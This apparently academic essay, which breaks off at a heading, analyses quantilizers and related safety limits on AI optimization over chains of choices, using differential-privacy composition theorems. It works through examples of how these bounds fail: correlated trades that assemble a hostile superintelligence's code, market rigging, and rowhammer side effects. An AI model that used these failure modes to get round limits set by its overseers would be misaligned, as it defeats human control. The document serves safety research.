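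When no tie falls at the threshold, a quantilizer reaches its extreme ratio on every action it takes. It multiplies each action's base probability by exactly 1/q, so every sequence of n actions it produces is (1/q)^n times as likely as under the base. This is a case of a general result in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012). If a distribution is conditioned on an event of probability q, the Rényi divergence of the new distribution from the original is ln(1/q) at every order, and these divergences add for independent choices. The chain's KL divergence is therefore n × ln(1/q), which equals the logarithm of its worst-case ratio.

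### Taylor's two games

Taylor illustrated the problem in 2015 with two identical games. In each, the agent says a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount. Under the base distribution, both numbers are uniform and independent. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 can treat the games separately or rank pairs of numbers by their total.

If the quantilizer treats the two games separately, it draws each number from the range 0.875 to 1. On a square chart of all possible pairs, these choices fill a small square of area 1/64 in the top right corner. If it ranks pairs instead, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These fill a triangle of area 1/8 in the same corner, which contains the small square. The triangle also includes pairs such as 0.6 and 0.95, where a strong result in one game makes up for a mediocre one in the other.

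| | Each game separately | Both games as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs it can choose | Both numbers at least 0.875 | Numbers that add up to at least 1.5 |
| Share of the base distribution | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| Probability of landing in the small square | 1 | 1/8 |
| Worst-case ratio | 64 | 8 |
| Average total score | 1.875 | 1.667 |

Now suppose all the hidden cost comes from pairs in the small square. The base lands there once in 64 attempts. Quantilizing the two choices separately lands there every time, so it causes 64 times the base's hidden cost. Quantilizing them as a pair lands there one time in eight, so it causes 8 times the base's hidden cost.

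So q = 1/8 means different things in the two cases. Separate quantilizing earns about 0.21 more in total, but it selects from a set one eighth as large. With q = 1/64, quantilizing the pair would have the same worst-case ratio as separate quantilizing and earn 1.882, so most of the difference in the table comes from selecting from a smaller set. The comparison also depends on where the harm lies. If each game had its own hidden cost and the two costs added up, separate quantilizing would multiply the expected total cost by at most 8.

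### Setting q for a whole chain

The total factor depends much more on the length of the chain than the single-choice bound suggests:

| q | 1 choice | 2 choices | 10 choices | 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 2.73 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 169 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.87 | 37,600 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 25 | 9.8 million | 7.9 × 10^69 |

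Designers can also start from a total factor K that they are willing to accept and work backwards. Setting (1/q)^n equal to K gives

q = K^(−1/n).

For K = 100 and n = 100, this is about 0.955, so the quantilizer discards only the worst 4.5% of the base distribution at each choice. For long chains, the discarded fraction is roughly (ln K)/n. With K = 100 and a year of 250 trading days, the trading agent could discard only 1.8% each day. It would keep cash on 43.0% of mornings instead of 44%, and its average score would rise from 0.31 to 0.316.

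When the base spreads scores evenly from 0 to 1, a quantilizer's average score is 1 − q/2, a gain of (1 − q)/2 over the base. If the total factor is limited to K = 100, the gains over 100 choices add up to 2.25. Over a million choices they add up to only 2.30, because the total gain can never exceed (ln K)/2. Since a fixed limit on the total factor also limits the total gain, the gain per choice falls towards zero as the chain gets longer.

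Using the same q at every choice gives the highest total gain when scores are evenly spread, but not for every distribution of scores. Suppose that at each of 100 choices, one action in a thousand scores 1 and the rest score 0. Using q = 0.955 throughout raises the expected number of successes from 0.1 to about 0.105. Using q = 0.01 for one choice and sampling from the base distribution for the other 99 gives the same total factor but raises the expected number to 0.199. Steinke describes the same problem as privacy budgeting. When the total ε is fixed, giving one analysis a larger share makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others, so the designer has to judge which analyses matter most.

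### Why some of the growth is unavoidable

A large factor can also be necessary for completing a task reliably. Suppose the base completes some task with probability s, and a different chooser always completes it. That chooser's worst-case ratio over sequences must be at least 1/s. If it multiplied the probability of every successful sequence by less than 1/s, their probabilities would sum to less than (1/s) × s = 1, and it would sometimes fail.

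Van Erven and Harremoës prove more generally that the largest ratio for any single outcome equals the largest ratio for any event, meaning any set of outcomes. So if one event has a high ratio, some outcome's ratio is at least as high. The argument makes no assumption about how the chooser works, so it applies equally to quantilizers, the exponential mechanism and a human expert who is better than the base.

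Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and the base gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The base completes the task with probability 0.9^100, or about one in 37,600. Any chooser that always completes it therefore has a worst-case ratio of at least 37,600. If completing the task were itself harmful, this chooser would cause 37,600 times as much hidden harm as the base.

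If the score ranks right steps above wrong ones, quantilizing each choice with q = 0.9 removes exactly the wrong steps. The quantilizer then always succeeds, and its ratio is no more than the unavoidable 37,600. A quantilizer over whole sequences that keeps only the successful ones has the same ratio.

A chooser that succeeds with probability p needs a ratio of at least p/s. A limit of K = 100 therefore caps the probability of success on this task at 100/37,600, or about 0.27%. The per-choice quantilizer with q = 0.955 reaches this cap. It gets each step right 94.2% of the time but succeeds at the whole task in only about one attempt in 380.

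The lower bound is much smaller for a task that tolerates mistakes. If 85 right steps out of 100 are enough, the base already succeeds 96% of the time, so the lower bound for a chooser that always succeeds is only 1.04. A per-choice quantilizer with q = 0.9 still has a ratio of 37,600, nearly all of which is unnecessary for the task.

When every step must go right, improving the base helps more than adjusting q. If the base gets each step right 99% of the time, certain success requires a ratio of only 2.73, and at 99.9% it requires 1.11. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to long tasks that the base can nearly always do. For tasks that the base almost never completes, no chooser can succeed reliably while keeping the worst-case ratio over sequences small.

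### Counting the selection in bits

In the November 2021 LessWrong post *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, itaibn0 argues that a quantilizer with q = 2^(−B) performs about as well on any goal as a perfect optimizer whose output is at most B bits long. One of the two may need a constant number of extra bits to match the other.

The quantilizer does as well as the optimizer because the number of possible outputs is limited. There are fewer than 2^(B+1) strings of at most B bits, so the best one makes up more than 1/2^(B+1) of them. If short strings also hold a fair share of the base distribution, the best one has a base probability of at least a constant fraction of 2^(−B). A quantilizer whose q is no larger than that probability can only pick strategies that score at least as well as that string.

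The other direction uses a fixed list of strategies produced by a pseudorandom number generator that imitates draws from the base. About one in 2^B of them belongs to the top fraction, so the first such strategy almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2^B places. The chance that none appears in the first 10 × 2^B places is about 1 in 22,000. The optimizer can identify that first strategy using B bits plus a few more for its position and a constant number of bits for the generator, so its best available output must be at least as good as that strategy.

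MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and they were generally not satisfied with it, so Itaibn0 judged quantilizers a failure.

The argument relies on a particular kind of base distribution. A commenter asked whether itaibn0 was assuming a uniform one, and the reply was that the argument assumes only that a strategy that takes B bits to specify turns up in about one in 2^B random strategies. This is plausible for random computer programs but may be badly wrong for human behaviour, where an action can be easy to describe and still very rare.

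The trading agent has only five actions, so three bits are enough to name any of them. A three-bit optimizer would rig the market every morning, with a hidden cost of 100. The quantilizer with q = 1/8 rigs it 8% of the time, with an average hidden cost of 9.6. The two become comparable again if rarer actions get longer names, of about log₂(1/γ(a)) bits each. Borrowing then takes four bits and rigging takes seven. A four-bit optimizer borrows every day and scores 0.75, close to the quantilizer's 0.74.

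The constant also matters because each extra bit can double the worst-case ratio, which is 1 divided by a strategy's base probability if the optimizer always takes that strategy. Ten extra bits would weaken the bound on hidden cost by a factor of 1,024. That may be tolerable when comparing scores at very small q, but it is far larger than the original factor of 8 for a quantilizer with q = 1/8.

Another commenter proposed quantilizing a model of human behaviour. For a coffee-making robot, nearly all random motor commands just make it twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands would need an extremely small q. Suppose instead that people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, and a model learns to imitate them. Quantilizing that model with q = 1/4 beats the average human. The commenter called this technically equivalent to a human imitator plus a superintelligent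 optimizer that outputs only two bits, which serve as the imitator's random seed.

Two bits select one of four seeds, so in practice this optimizer does best-of-4 sampling from the base. B bits allow best-of-N sampling with N = 2^B, which has exactly the same bound on hidden cost as a quantilizer with q = 2^(−B).

Best-of-N and the quantilizer still differ. When every possible output is very unlikely, the KL divergence of best-of-N is about (N − 1)/N lower than ln N, according to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). For eight draws this gives about 1.20, compared with 2.08 for the quantilizer with q = 1/8. The commenter also noted that the two designs may work differently internally, which may affect how likely the AI is to use rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. A limit on the number of output bits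 does not cover side effects of the computation that produces them.

Over n choices, the bits add up to n × log₂(1/q), the base-2 logarithm of the multiplied bound. The trading agent with q = 0.2 uses 2.3 bits of selection each morning and 580 bits over a year of 250 trading days, about as many as in a 72-character text message. The 100-step task needs 15.2 bits to guarantee success. Limiting the total factor to 100 allows 6.6 bits for the whole chain, regardless of its length.

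With q = 0.955, each choice gets only 0.066 bits. An optimizer can't send 0.066 bits, so at this setting the equivalence makes sense only for the whole chain. Even then, a per-choice quantilizer can do worse than an optimizer with the same total, because the quantilizer spreads the 6.6 bits evenly, while the optimizer can use them all on the one choice where they help most, as in the example with rare successes. A constant overhead of ten bits per choice would add 1,000 bits over 100 choices, far more than the selection itself. An optimizer that describes the whole sequence in one program has that overhead only once.

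Itaibn0's pessimism is therefore more justified for long chains than for single choices. An optimizer that can only pick one of five human-like actions can do little that a human would not. With 580 bits, an optimizer can pick one particular year of trading from more than 10^174 possibilities, even though each day in that year looks like something a human trader might do.

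## Which hidden costs reach the multiplied bound

A hidden cost reaches the multiplied factor of (1/q)^n only if it occurs entirely in sequences that the quantilizer makes (1/q)^n times as likely. Many harms don't meet this condition. If each choice does separate damage, the factor for the total stays at 1/q, however many choices there are.

### Separate harms

Suppose an agent makes n independent choices and the total hidden cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each choice:

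C = c₁(a₁) + c₂(a₂) + … + cₙ(aₙ).

The single-choice bound applies to each term, so the quantilizer's average of cᵢ is at most 1/q times the base's average of cᵢ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the same bound holds for C.

Human traders cause an average hidden cost of 1.2 a day, or 300 over a year of 250 trading days. The trading agent with q = 0.2 causes 6.0 a day, or 1,500 over the year. This is only five times the human total, even though the agent makes some year-long sequences of trades more than 10^174 times as likely. The proof works for any rule with a limited worst-case ratio, including the exponential mechanism, which causes 1,375 over the year at β = ln 16. If q varies between choices, the total grows by a factor of at most the largest value of 1/q, instead of the product of all the values.

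Additivity therefore lets designers optimize much harder. To keep the total factor at 100 over 100 choices, they would need q = 0.955 without additivity but could use q = 0.01 with it. If scores are evenly spread, the smaller q raises the total gain over the base from 2.25 to 49.5.

Researchers who study recommender systems rely on the same fact. A streaming service may want to estimate how well a new policy for filling its home page would perform, using only records from the old policy. The standard method weights each recorded page by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a page with many slots, that ratio is a product of one ratio per slot. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016) reports that this makes the variance of the estimate grow exponentially with the number of slots, and that no method can avoid this growth in the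 worst case. The paper avoids it by assuming that each slot contributes separately to the page's total reward.

Vlassis, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Control Variates for Slate Off-Policy Evaluation*, show how much the additive assumption reduces the variance when the old policy fills each slot independently and uniformly at random. With ten slots and 100 possible items for each, the variance scales with 10 × 100² = 100,000 under the assumption, compared with 100^20 = 10^40 without it. The old records must still include every item in every slot, but not every combination. Similarly, if a quantilizer's costs are additive and its choices independent, designers need to trust the base only one choice at a time, so they need not have seen a human borrow ten days running.

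*Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024) points out that the assumption ignores every interaction between slots.

### Taylor's trading program

Taylor had the same concern about quantilizers and illustrated it with an extreme case. An AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution gives each move a probability of 1/2. Another computer records the moves, writing 0 for a purchase and 1 for a sale. After a million moves, or nearly two years of round-the-clock trading, it runs the file as a program. If the AI sells only in the minutes that correspond to a 1 in the source code of a hostile superintelligence, the other computer will start that superintelligence.

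Each move has a base probability of 1/2, so the AI makes it at most twice as likely. But the base produces this exact sequence with probability 2^(−1,000,000), so the AI has made the sequence 2^1,000,000 times as likely, a factor with 301,030 digits. Nearly all the harm comes from the correlation between moves, since no single sale does any damage. Designers who assume additive costs would therefore wrongly conclude that the AI causes at most twice the base's hidden harm.

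Taylor notes that quantilizing each minute separately would not lead to this outcome. With q = 1/2, a quantilizer always makes the move with the higher score, so for given prices it produces one particular sequence, which is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under the base. But the scores depend on share prices, which are unrelated to the hostile program's source code. If each minute's better move is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, independently of the other minutes, the quantilizer writes the program exactly as rarely as the base does. The expected harm therefore does not rise, even though the probability ratio reaches its maximum.

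That reassurance depends on each score covering only the next minute. Suppose instead that each move's score is the expected profit over the full two years, and that the hostile program would credit the fund with a fortune. In the last minute, if the file matches the program so far, the matching move scores higher and the quantilizer makes it. The matching move in the minute before therefore also leads to the fortune, so it scores higher too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier minute, so the quantilizer writes the whole program with certainty.

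A milder quantilizer would still fail to write the program. With q = 0.8, the favoured move has a probability of 0.625, so even a quantilizer that favoured the matching move every time would complete the program with probability about 10^(−204,120). That is 10^96,910 times the base's probability but still practically zero, so an enormous ratio matters only if the base's expected cost is not just as tiny.

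Taylor suspected that independent quantilizing is usually not dangerous. She asked, but did not answer, whether some assumption about costs could permit it while still ruling out the AI that writes the hostile program. Such an assumption would have to allow more kinds of cost than additivity does, but fewer than the original bound, which allows any nonnegative cost.

Her intuition is reasonable for harms that require an exact and arbitrary pattern of moves, but weaker for harms that build up gradually. Suppose q = 0.8 and the share price rises steadily, so buying scores higher every minute. Over 1,000 minutes, the quantilizer buys about 625 times and sells about 375 times. Suppose harm occurs if purchases exceed sales by at least 200, because the fund can then no longer sell its holding without moving the price. The quantilizer causes this harm about 95% of the time, while the base, which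 in effect tosses a fair coin each minute, causes it about once in 7 billion attempts. No single move is more than 1.25 times as likely as under the base, and the example does not depend on a strange second computer.

### Costs that involve a few choices at a time

One possible answer to Taylor's question is to limit how many choices can interact. We derive the bound below from the single-choice inequality, and nobody seems to have published a version for quantilizers.

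Suppose the total hidden cost is a sum of nonnegative terms, and each term depends on at most k of the n independent choices. Take one term and multiply the inequality Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q over only the choices that the term depends on. The other choices make no difference, because their probabilities add up to 1 under both rules. The quantilizer's average for this term is therefore at most (1/q)^k times the base's, and adding up the terms gives

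quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (1/q)^k × base's expected cost.

With k = 1 this is the additive theorem, and with k = n it is the multiplied bound. For values in between, the bound does not depend on the length of the chain.

The trading agent can reach this bound exactly. Suppose there is a hidden cost of 1 for each window of five consecutive trading days with borrowing on every day. A year of 250 trading days contains 246 five-day windows, counting overlaps. The base's expected cost is 246/100,000, or about 0.0025, and the agent's is 246/32, or about 7.7. The agent's expected cost is therefore 5^5 = 3,125 times the base's, and this ratio would be the same over ten years.

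Designers who want to keep the total factor at 100 can then set q according to k instead of n. The gains in this table are for evenly spread scores:

| Choices that can interact (k) | q at every choice | Average gain per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.02 |

Each term must be nonnegative, not only their sum. Suppose a lender expects the fund to borrow on 25 days in the year, and the hidden cost is the square of the difference between 25 and the actual number of days. Multiplying out the square gives terms that involve at most two days each, but some of them are negative. The base's expected cost is 22.5. The trading agent borrows on about 125 days and has an expected cost of about 10,060, which is 447 times the base's. If every term were nonnegative, the ratio could be at most (1/q)² = 25.

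Other harms depend on every choice in the chain and still have a small factor. For example, regulators might close the fund if it ever rigs the market. This outcome depends on all 250 days, but a single day of rigging is enough to cause it. To bound such cases, we can treat the base as a mixture that behaves exactly like the quantilizer with probability q and otherwise draws from the remaining probability. Suppose that whenever the quantilizer causes a catastrophe, some k of its choices were enough to cause it, whatever the others were. The base makes those same k choices with probability at least q^k, so it causes the catastrophe at least q^k times as often as the quantilizer.

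For the closure of the fund, k is 1, so the factor is at most 5. The actual factor is 1.09, because human traders rig the market at least once in 92% of years. If the catastrophe is a run of five borrowing days at any point in the year, the factor is at most 3,125. The agent causes it in 98.6% of years and human traders in 0.22%, a factor of about 445. In the example of the growing shareholding, the harm requires 600 purchases out of 1,000 moves, so k is 600 and this bound gives almost no protection.

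Statisticians use similar assumptions for other purposes. *Exploiting Neighborhood Interference with Low Order Interactions under Unit Randomized Design* (2022) studies experiments in which one person's treatment also affects that person's neighbours in a network, and assumes a limit on how many treatments can interact. A limit of one makes the effects additive, and a limit larger than anyone's number of neighbours allows any pattern. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation for Slate Recommendations* (2023) notes that the additive assumption for web pages extends in the same way to combined effects of several slots. Both papers use the limit to make estimates from limited data more reliable, but a quantilizer's designers would need it to hold for harms they cannot measure, so it is hard to know what value of k to choose.

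### When earlier choices change later ones

The bound for k choices can fail when the choices available depend on earlier ones. Suppose that after five straight days of borrowing, the lender demands repayment and the only action left on the sixth day is to default. Traders can't default at any other time. The cost depends on one action, the default, so k = 1 and the bound would be a factor of 5. But the actual factor is 3,125, because the agent reaches the sixth day with default as its only option 5⁵ times as often as human traders do.

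The proof fails because it treats the sixth choice as if the agent and the human traders faced it equally often. The single-choice inequality limits what the quantilizer does after a given history, but earlier choices have already changed how likely that history is. The bound holds if k counts every choice that influences the cost, including those that influence it only through later choices. Here k is 6 and the bound is 15,625. In a long chain where each choice affects the next, k grows to n.

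In a medical example from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a program controls insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and its proxy score counts the cost of the insulin. One trained program tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. The distributions of doses look alike, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose levels are far outside the healthy range.

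### Kosoy's penalties on states

The standard model for choices with lasting effects is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The current state must therefore include anything from the past that affects what happens next. For the insulin program, the state might include the patient's glucose level and recent doses.

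The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to MDPs by attaching hidden costs to states. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, assumes that each state has an unknown penalty, never negative, which the agent incurs every time it visits. Later visits count for less, by a fixed discount factor per step. Let v(s) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s, and let v₀(s) be the same share for the base policy. The single-choice proof then works with states in place of actions:

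agent's expected penalty ≤ (largest value of v(s)/v₀(s)) × base's expected penalty.

This bound contains no factors that multiply along the chain. It is also the best possible bound, because the whole penalty could occur in the state with the largest ratio.

Kosoy calls a policy "quantilal" if it maximizes the average reward minus η times this largest ratio, where η is the base's expected penalty in units of reward. If the agent could divide its time among states in any way, such a policy would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. But an agent often has to pass through some states to reach others, so it can divide its time only in certain ways.

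Kosoy finds the best policy with a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state, and the guaranteed value of the policy. There are four kinds of constraint:

- The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1.
- The time spent in each state equals the flow into it from the starting distribution and from other states, after discounting.
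- The agent spends no time in any state that the base never visits.
- For every state s that the base visits, the guaranteed value is at most the average reward minus η × v(s)/v₀(s).

In each state, the policy then takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the time spent in the state. The method gives an exact answer in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An earlier result of Kosoy's only approximated the policy, though to any chosen accuracy.

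A simplified version of the trading agent shows what the method gains. Each day it either borrows or does not, and the state is the number of consecutive days of borrowing so far. Human traders borrow on 10% of days, and the per-choice quantilizer with q = 0.2 borrows on 50%. The last column shows an agent that borrows as often as it can while spending at most 5 times the human traders' share of time in any state. This cap is easier to calculate with than Kosoy's η and involves the same kind of trade-off. The figures are long-run shares of time without discounting.

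| Consecutive days of borrowing | Human traders | Per-choice quantilizer | State ratio capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9% | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 6.25% | 0.45% |
| 4 | 0.009% | 3.125% | 0.045% |
| 5 or more | 0.001% | 3.125% | 0.005% |
| *Largest ratio to human traders* | 1 | 3,125 | 5 |

Both agents borrow half the time. The capped agent borrows on 90% of the days that follow a day without borrowing and on 10% of the days that follow a day with it. It therefore borrows five days in a row only five times as often as human traders do.

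The capped agent exceeds the per-choice limit on some days, since 90% is nine times the human rate. Over a year of 250 days, a strict alternation between borrowing and not borrowing is about 10^119 times as likely as under the base. This is harmless if only the states matter, but the cap would not protect against a harm that depended on the alternation itself.

The distinction between paths and states also matters for estimating a policy's results from old data. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) describes two policies that visit every state equally often but choose different actions, so the probability ratios of their paths multiply while the ratios of time spent in each state stay at 1. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the path ratio grows from 2.8 over 4 steps to 5.8 billion over 64. According to the survey, the ratios of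 time spent in each state are enough in a true MDP, without the path ratio.

A limit on average divergence between action choices cannot replace the limit on states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent following the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving permanently into a bad state that the proxy rewards. A new policy doubles that chance. The share of time in the bad state rises by between a quarter and a third, and the true reward falls below the base policy's. Because the two policies differ only in how often they take one rare action, the average divergence per step shrinks towards zero as that action becomes rarer and the horizon longer. A penalty on this divergence therefore cannot outweigh the gain in proxy score, however heavily the designers weight it. The result holds for KL divergence and every other measure in the same broad family.

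Limits on states do not always separate good improvements from bad ones either. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in each of four small gridworlds: a safe starting policy, one trained on a flawed reward and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty for diverging from the safe policy's state visits ranked the policy trained on the true reward first, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the real improvement.

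Kosoy's assumption excludes any harm that the state does not record. In Taylor's trading example, a state with only the current share price and the fund's holdings leaves out the file on the other computer. Designers could add the file's contents to the state, but there would be about 2^1,000,001 possible files, counting partly written ones. A method that runs in polynomial time in the number of states would never finish, and the ratio for the state with the hostile program would be 2^1,000,000 again. The designers also need to know how the environment moves between states, and the base must visit every state that the agent might need.

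The same difficulty arises when a language model writes text. If the state is everything written so far, only one sequence of words leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this setting, the KL divergence between two policies' state visits equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences between their action choices. The worst-case ratio behaves similarly, because the ratio for each state is the ratio for the sequence that leads to it.

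## Composition theorems for the exponential mechanism, and why quantilizers gain nothing from them

The multiplied bound describes a chain in which every choice departs from the base distribution as far as the rule allows. An exponential mechanism almost never produces such a chain. It sometimes picks a low-scoring action, which has a negative log-ratio, and over many choices the negative log-ratios cancel most of the positive ones. Composition theorems from differential privacy measure how much cancels, and they also apply to an agent's departure from its base distribution. When no tie falls at its threshold, a quantilizer gains nothing from these theorems because every action it takes has the same log-ratio.

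### From adding losses to adding squares

Basic composition limits the total privacy loss to nε, but the loss gets that high only if every output is as revealing as possible, which is rare. Advanced composition theorems set aside a small probability, the slack δ, for the rarest outputs and bound the loss on the rest. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved the first such theorem in 2010. A version in *PREM* (2025) limits the total loss to

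nε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) + ε√(2n ln(1/δ)).

The first term covers the average loss and is about nε²/2 when ε is small. The second covers chance variation around that average and grows with √n. If ε is small enough for the second term to dominate, making 100 times as many queries increases the total privacy loss only about tenfold.

This theorem has to allow for any differentially private algorithm, whose loss may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, introduced a stricter condition, bounded range, which the exponential mechanism satisfies. For any two similar datasets, its losses all lie in an interval of length ε, such as −0.3ε to 0.7ε. Halving the length of the interval halves the second term, and their bound is

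nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(1/δ)/2).

Cesar and Rogers (2020), in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*, cut the first term to a quarter. The average loss is a KL divergence, and Hoeffding's lemma limits it to ε²/8, as it does for a single choice. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* credits the result to them and simplifies the proof. The bookkeeping uses concentrated differential privacy, a definition that requires the Rényi divergence of every order α to be at most αρ for some fixed ρ. The values of ρ add up over a chain, and a total of ρ converts to a loss of at most ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) with slack δ. Putting in ρ = nε²/8 gives

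nε²/8 + ε√(n ln(1/δ)/2).

The value ε²/8 is nearly exact for small ε but too high for large ε. In October 2025, Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, found the exact value for the worst bounded-range mechanism:

ε/(e^ε − 1) + ln((e^ε − 1)/ε) − 1.

This ρ is 0.123 at ε = 1, where the simpler formula gives 0.125, and 4.92 at ε = 8, where the simpler formula gives 8. It equals the largest KL divergence that a bounded-range mechanism can have, so no smaller ρ works for all such mechanisms.

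For 10,000 choices with ε = 0.0597 and a slack of one in a million, the theorems give these limits:

| Theorem | Limit on the total loss |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | 597 |
| Advanced composition | 49.2 |
| Bounded range, average loss up to ε²/2 | 33.5 |
| Bounded range, average loss up to ε²/8 | 20.1 |
| Bounded range, exact value of ρ | 20.1 |

### The best possible bounds and the cost of adaptivity

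These limits all come from general inequalities, which are slightly loose at each step. In *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2020) looked for the smallest slack needed for any given total loss. They first found the worst bounded-range mechanism, which has only two outcomes, one with a loss of t and the other with a loss of t − ε, where t lies between 0 and ε. Randomly processing its output can simulate any other bounded-range mechanism with the same t, and processing cannot reveal more about the data.

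The total loss then behaves like a random walk that goes up by t or down by ε − t at each choice. A larger t makes the upward step longer but less likely. When an analyst fixes all the queries in advance, the worst case uses the same t throughout, and computing it takes a number of steps proportional to n².

Dong and colleagues report that, for a fixed total loss, this bound allows about four times as many queries as the best bound for general differentially private algorithms, and about twice as many as the 2019 bounded-range theorem. The factor of four makes sense because the interval of possible losses is half as long and the total grows roughly with √n. Jinshuo's blog post about the same work, *Exponential Mechanisms*, compares it with the classical analysis of counting queries. One person's record can only push the counts in one direction, which halves the interval again. In the limit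 of many queries fixed in advance, the two halvings reduce the total loss by a factor of four or, for the same total loss, allow 16 times as many queries.

For exponential mechanisms, letting the analyst choose each query after seeing the earlier answers makes the worst case slightly worse. The analyst does better with a long but unlikely upward step after several downward steps, and with a short, likely one after several upward steps. This freedom makes no difference for general differentially private algorithms, because the worst mechanism is the same whatever has happened so far. Dong and colleagues prove that with n ≥ 4 exponential mechanism queries, the adaptive analyst needs strictly more slack for every total loss from 0 to (n − 3)ε. The gap disappears once the total loss reaches (n − 1)ε, close to the basic limit.

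For two choices with ε = 1, their formulas show that the probability of any event can differ between the two datasets by at most 0.288 if both choices are fixed in advance, and by at most 0.303 if the second can depend on the first. They believe that this gap is generally small and conjecture that it vanishes as the number of choices grows, but they prove neither. The exact adaptive bound takes too long to compute for long chains, but their faster approximation still allows about three times as many queries as earlier bounds in some settings.

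For an agent, t depends on how common high-scoring actions are under the base distribution. In the two-choice example, the worst case starts with 38% of the base probability on the high-scoring action. In the next choice, the high-scoring action has 65% of the base probability if the agent took the first one, and 17% if it didn't. A similar pattern can arise without an adversary, as in a market where one profitable trade makes the next one easier to find.

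### The bound against the base distribution

The proofs need only one fact about each choice: whatever has happened before, its log-ratio lies in an interval of fixed length. For an exponential mechanism with scores from 0 to 1, the log-ratio against the base lies in an interval of length β. The same theorem therefore applies with β in place of ε. Over n choices, the total log-ratio is at most

nβ²/8 + β√(n ln(1/δ)/2),

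except with probability δ.

The first term limits the average total, because each choice has a KL divergence of at most β²/8 and the divergences add up. The second term limits how far the total can rise above that average by chance. It grows as the slack δ shrinks, but only as the square root of log(1/δ), so reducing δ from one in a million to one in a trillion raises it by 41%.

To prove the bound, let L be the log-ratio of one choice. Hoeffding's lemma, combined with the limit on the average, gives for any positive λ

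average of exp(λL) ≤ exp((λ + λ²)β²/8).

This inequality holds after every possible history, so we can work backwards from the last choice and multiply the n inequalities together. The average of exp(λ × total) is therefore at most exp(n(λ + λ²)β²/8). A nonnegative quantity exceeds x times its average with probability at most 1/x. Applying this to exp(λ × total) and picking the best λ gives the bound.

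The inequality holds for adaptive choices because it does not assume that choices are independent. The agent's past may change its options, its scores and the position of the interval, but it cannot make the interval longer than β. The inequality also holds for histories that no human trader has produced, as long as the designers have specified a base distribution for them.

The strength can change from one choice to the next. If the agent uses strengths β₁, β₂ and so on, the bound holds with the sum of their squares in place of nβ². Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* that this kind of accounting remains valid even when earlier outcomes determine later strengths, as long as the total stays within a budget fixed beforehand. A budget that covers 10,000 choices at β = 0.0597 could instead cover a single choice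 at β = 5.97.

More exact methods can fail when later strengths may depend on earlier results. Ganev and colleagues derive the complete curve of slack against loss for a single bounded-range choice, and designers can combine such curves numerically over a chain if they fix every strength in advance. But *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) constructs two-step chains that exceed an exact budget because the second mechanism depends on the first result. Ganev and colleagues also give a bound that compares each choice with a shift between two normal distributions, and this bound still holds when the strengths change. It works best when most of the budget is used to add normally distributed noise. For 10,000 exponential choices at β = 0.0597, it gives a total of about 24, which is worse than 20.1.

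The theorem tightens the bound much less when β is large. With a slack of one in a million, the √n term dominates only while β is below about 21/√n. For a year of 250 days, the trading agent's β = ln 16 is well above that. Using the exact value of ρ, the theorem bounds the agent's total log-ratio at about 328, against a true maximum of 402. Its actual totals are much lower and exceed about 120 only once in a million years, but a designer who knew only β could not infer this.

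Privacy and departure from the base need separate limits over a chain, as they do for a single choice. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) select replies from a language model by adding random noise to each candidate's reward score and returning the candidate with the highest result. With many candidates, this becomes an exponential mechanism with the language model as its base. The privacy guarantee protects the people whose preferences trained the reward model. In one of their examples, each person can change a score by at most 0.1, and noise that gives ε = 0.8 causes no loss of reply quality beyond what errors in the reward model already cause. That noise corresponds to β = 4. If rewards run from 0 to 1, over 100 replies the same theorem limits the privacy loss to 29 and the log-ratio against the language model to 305.

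### Why a quantilizer gets no saving

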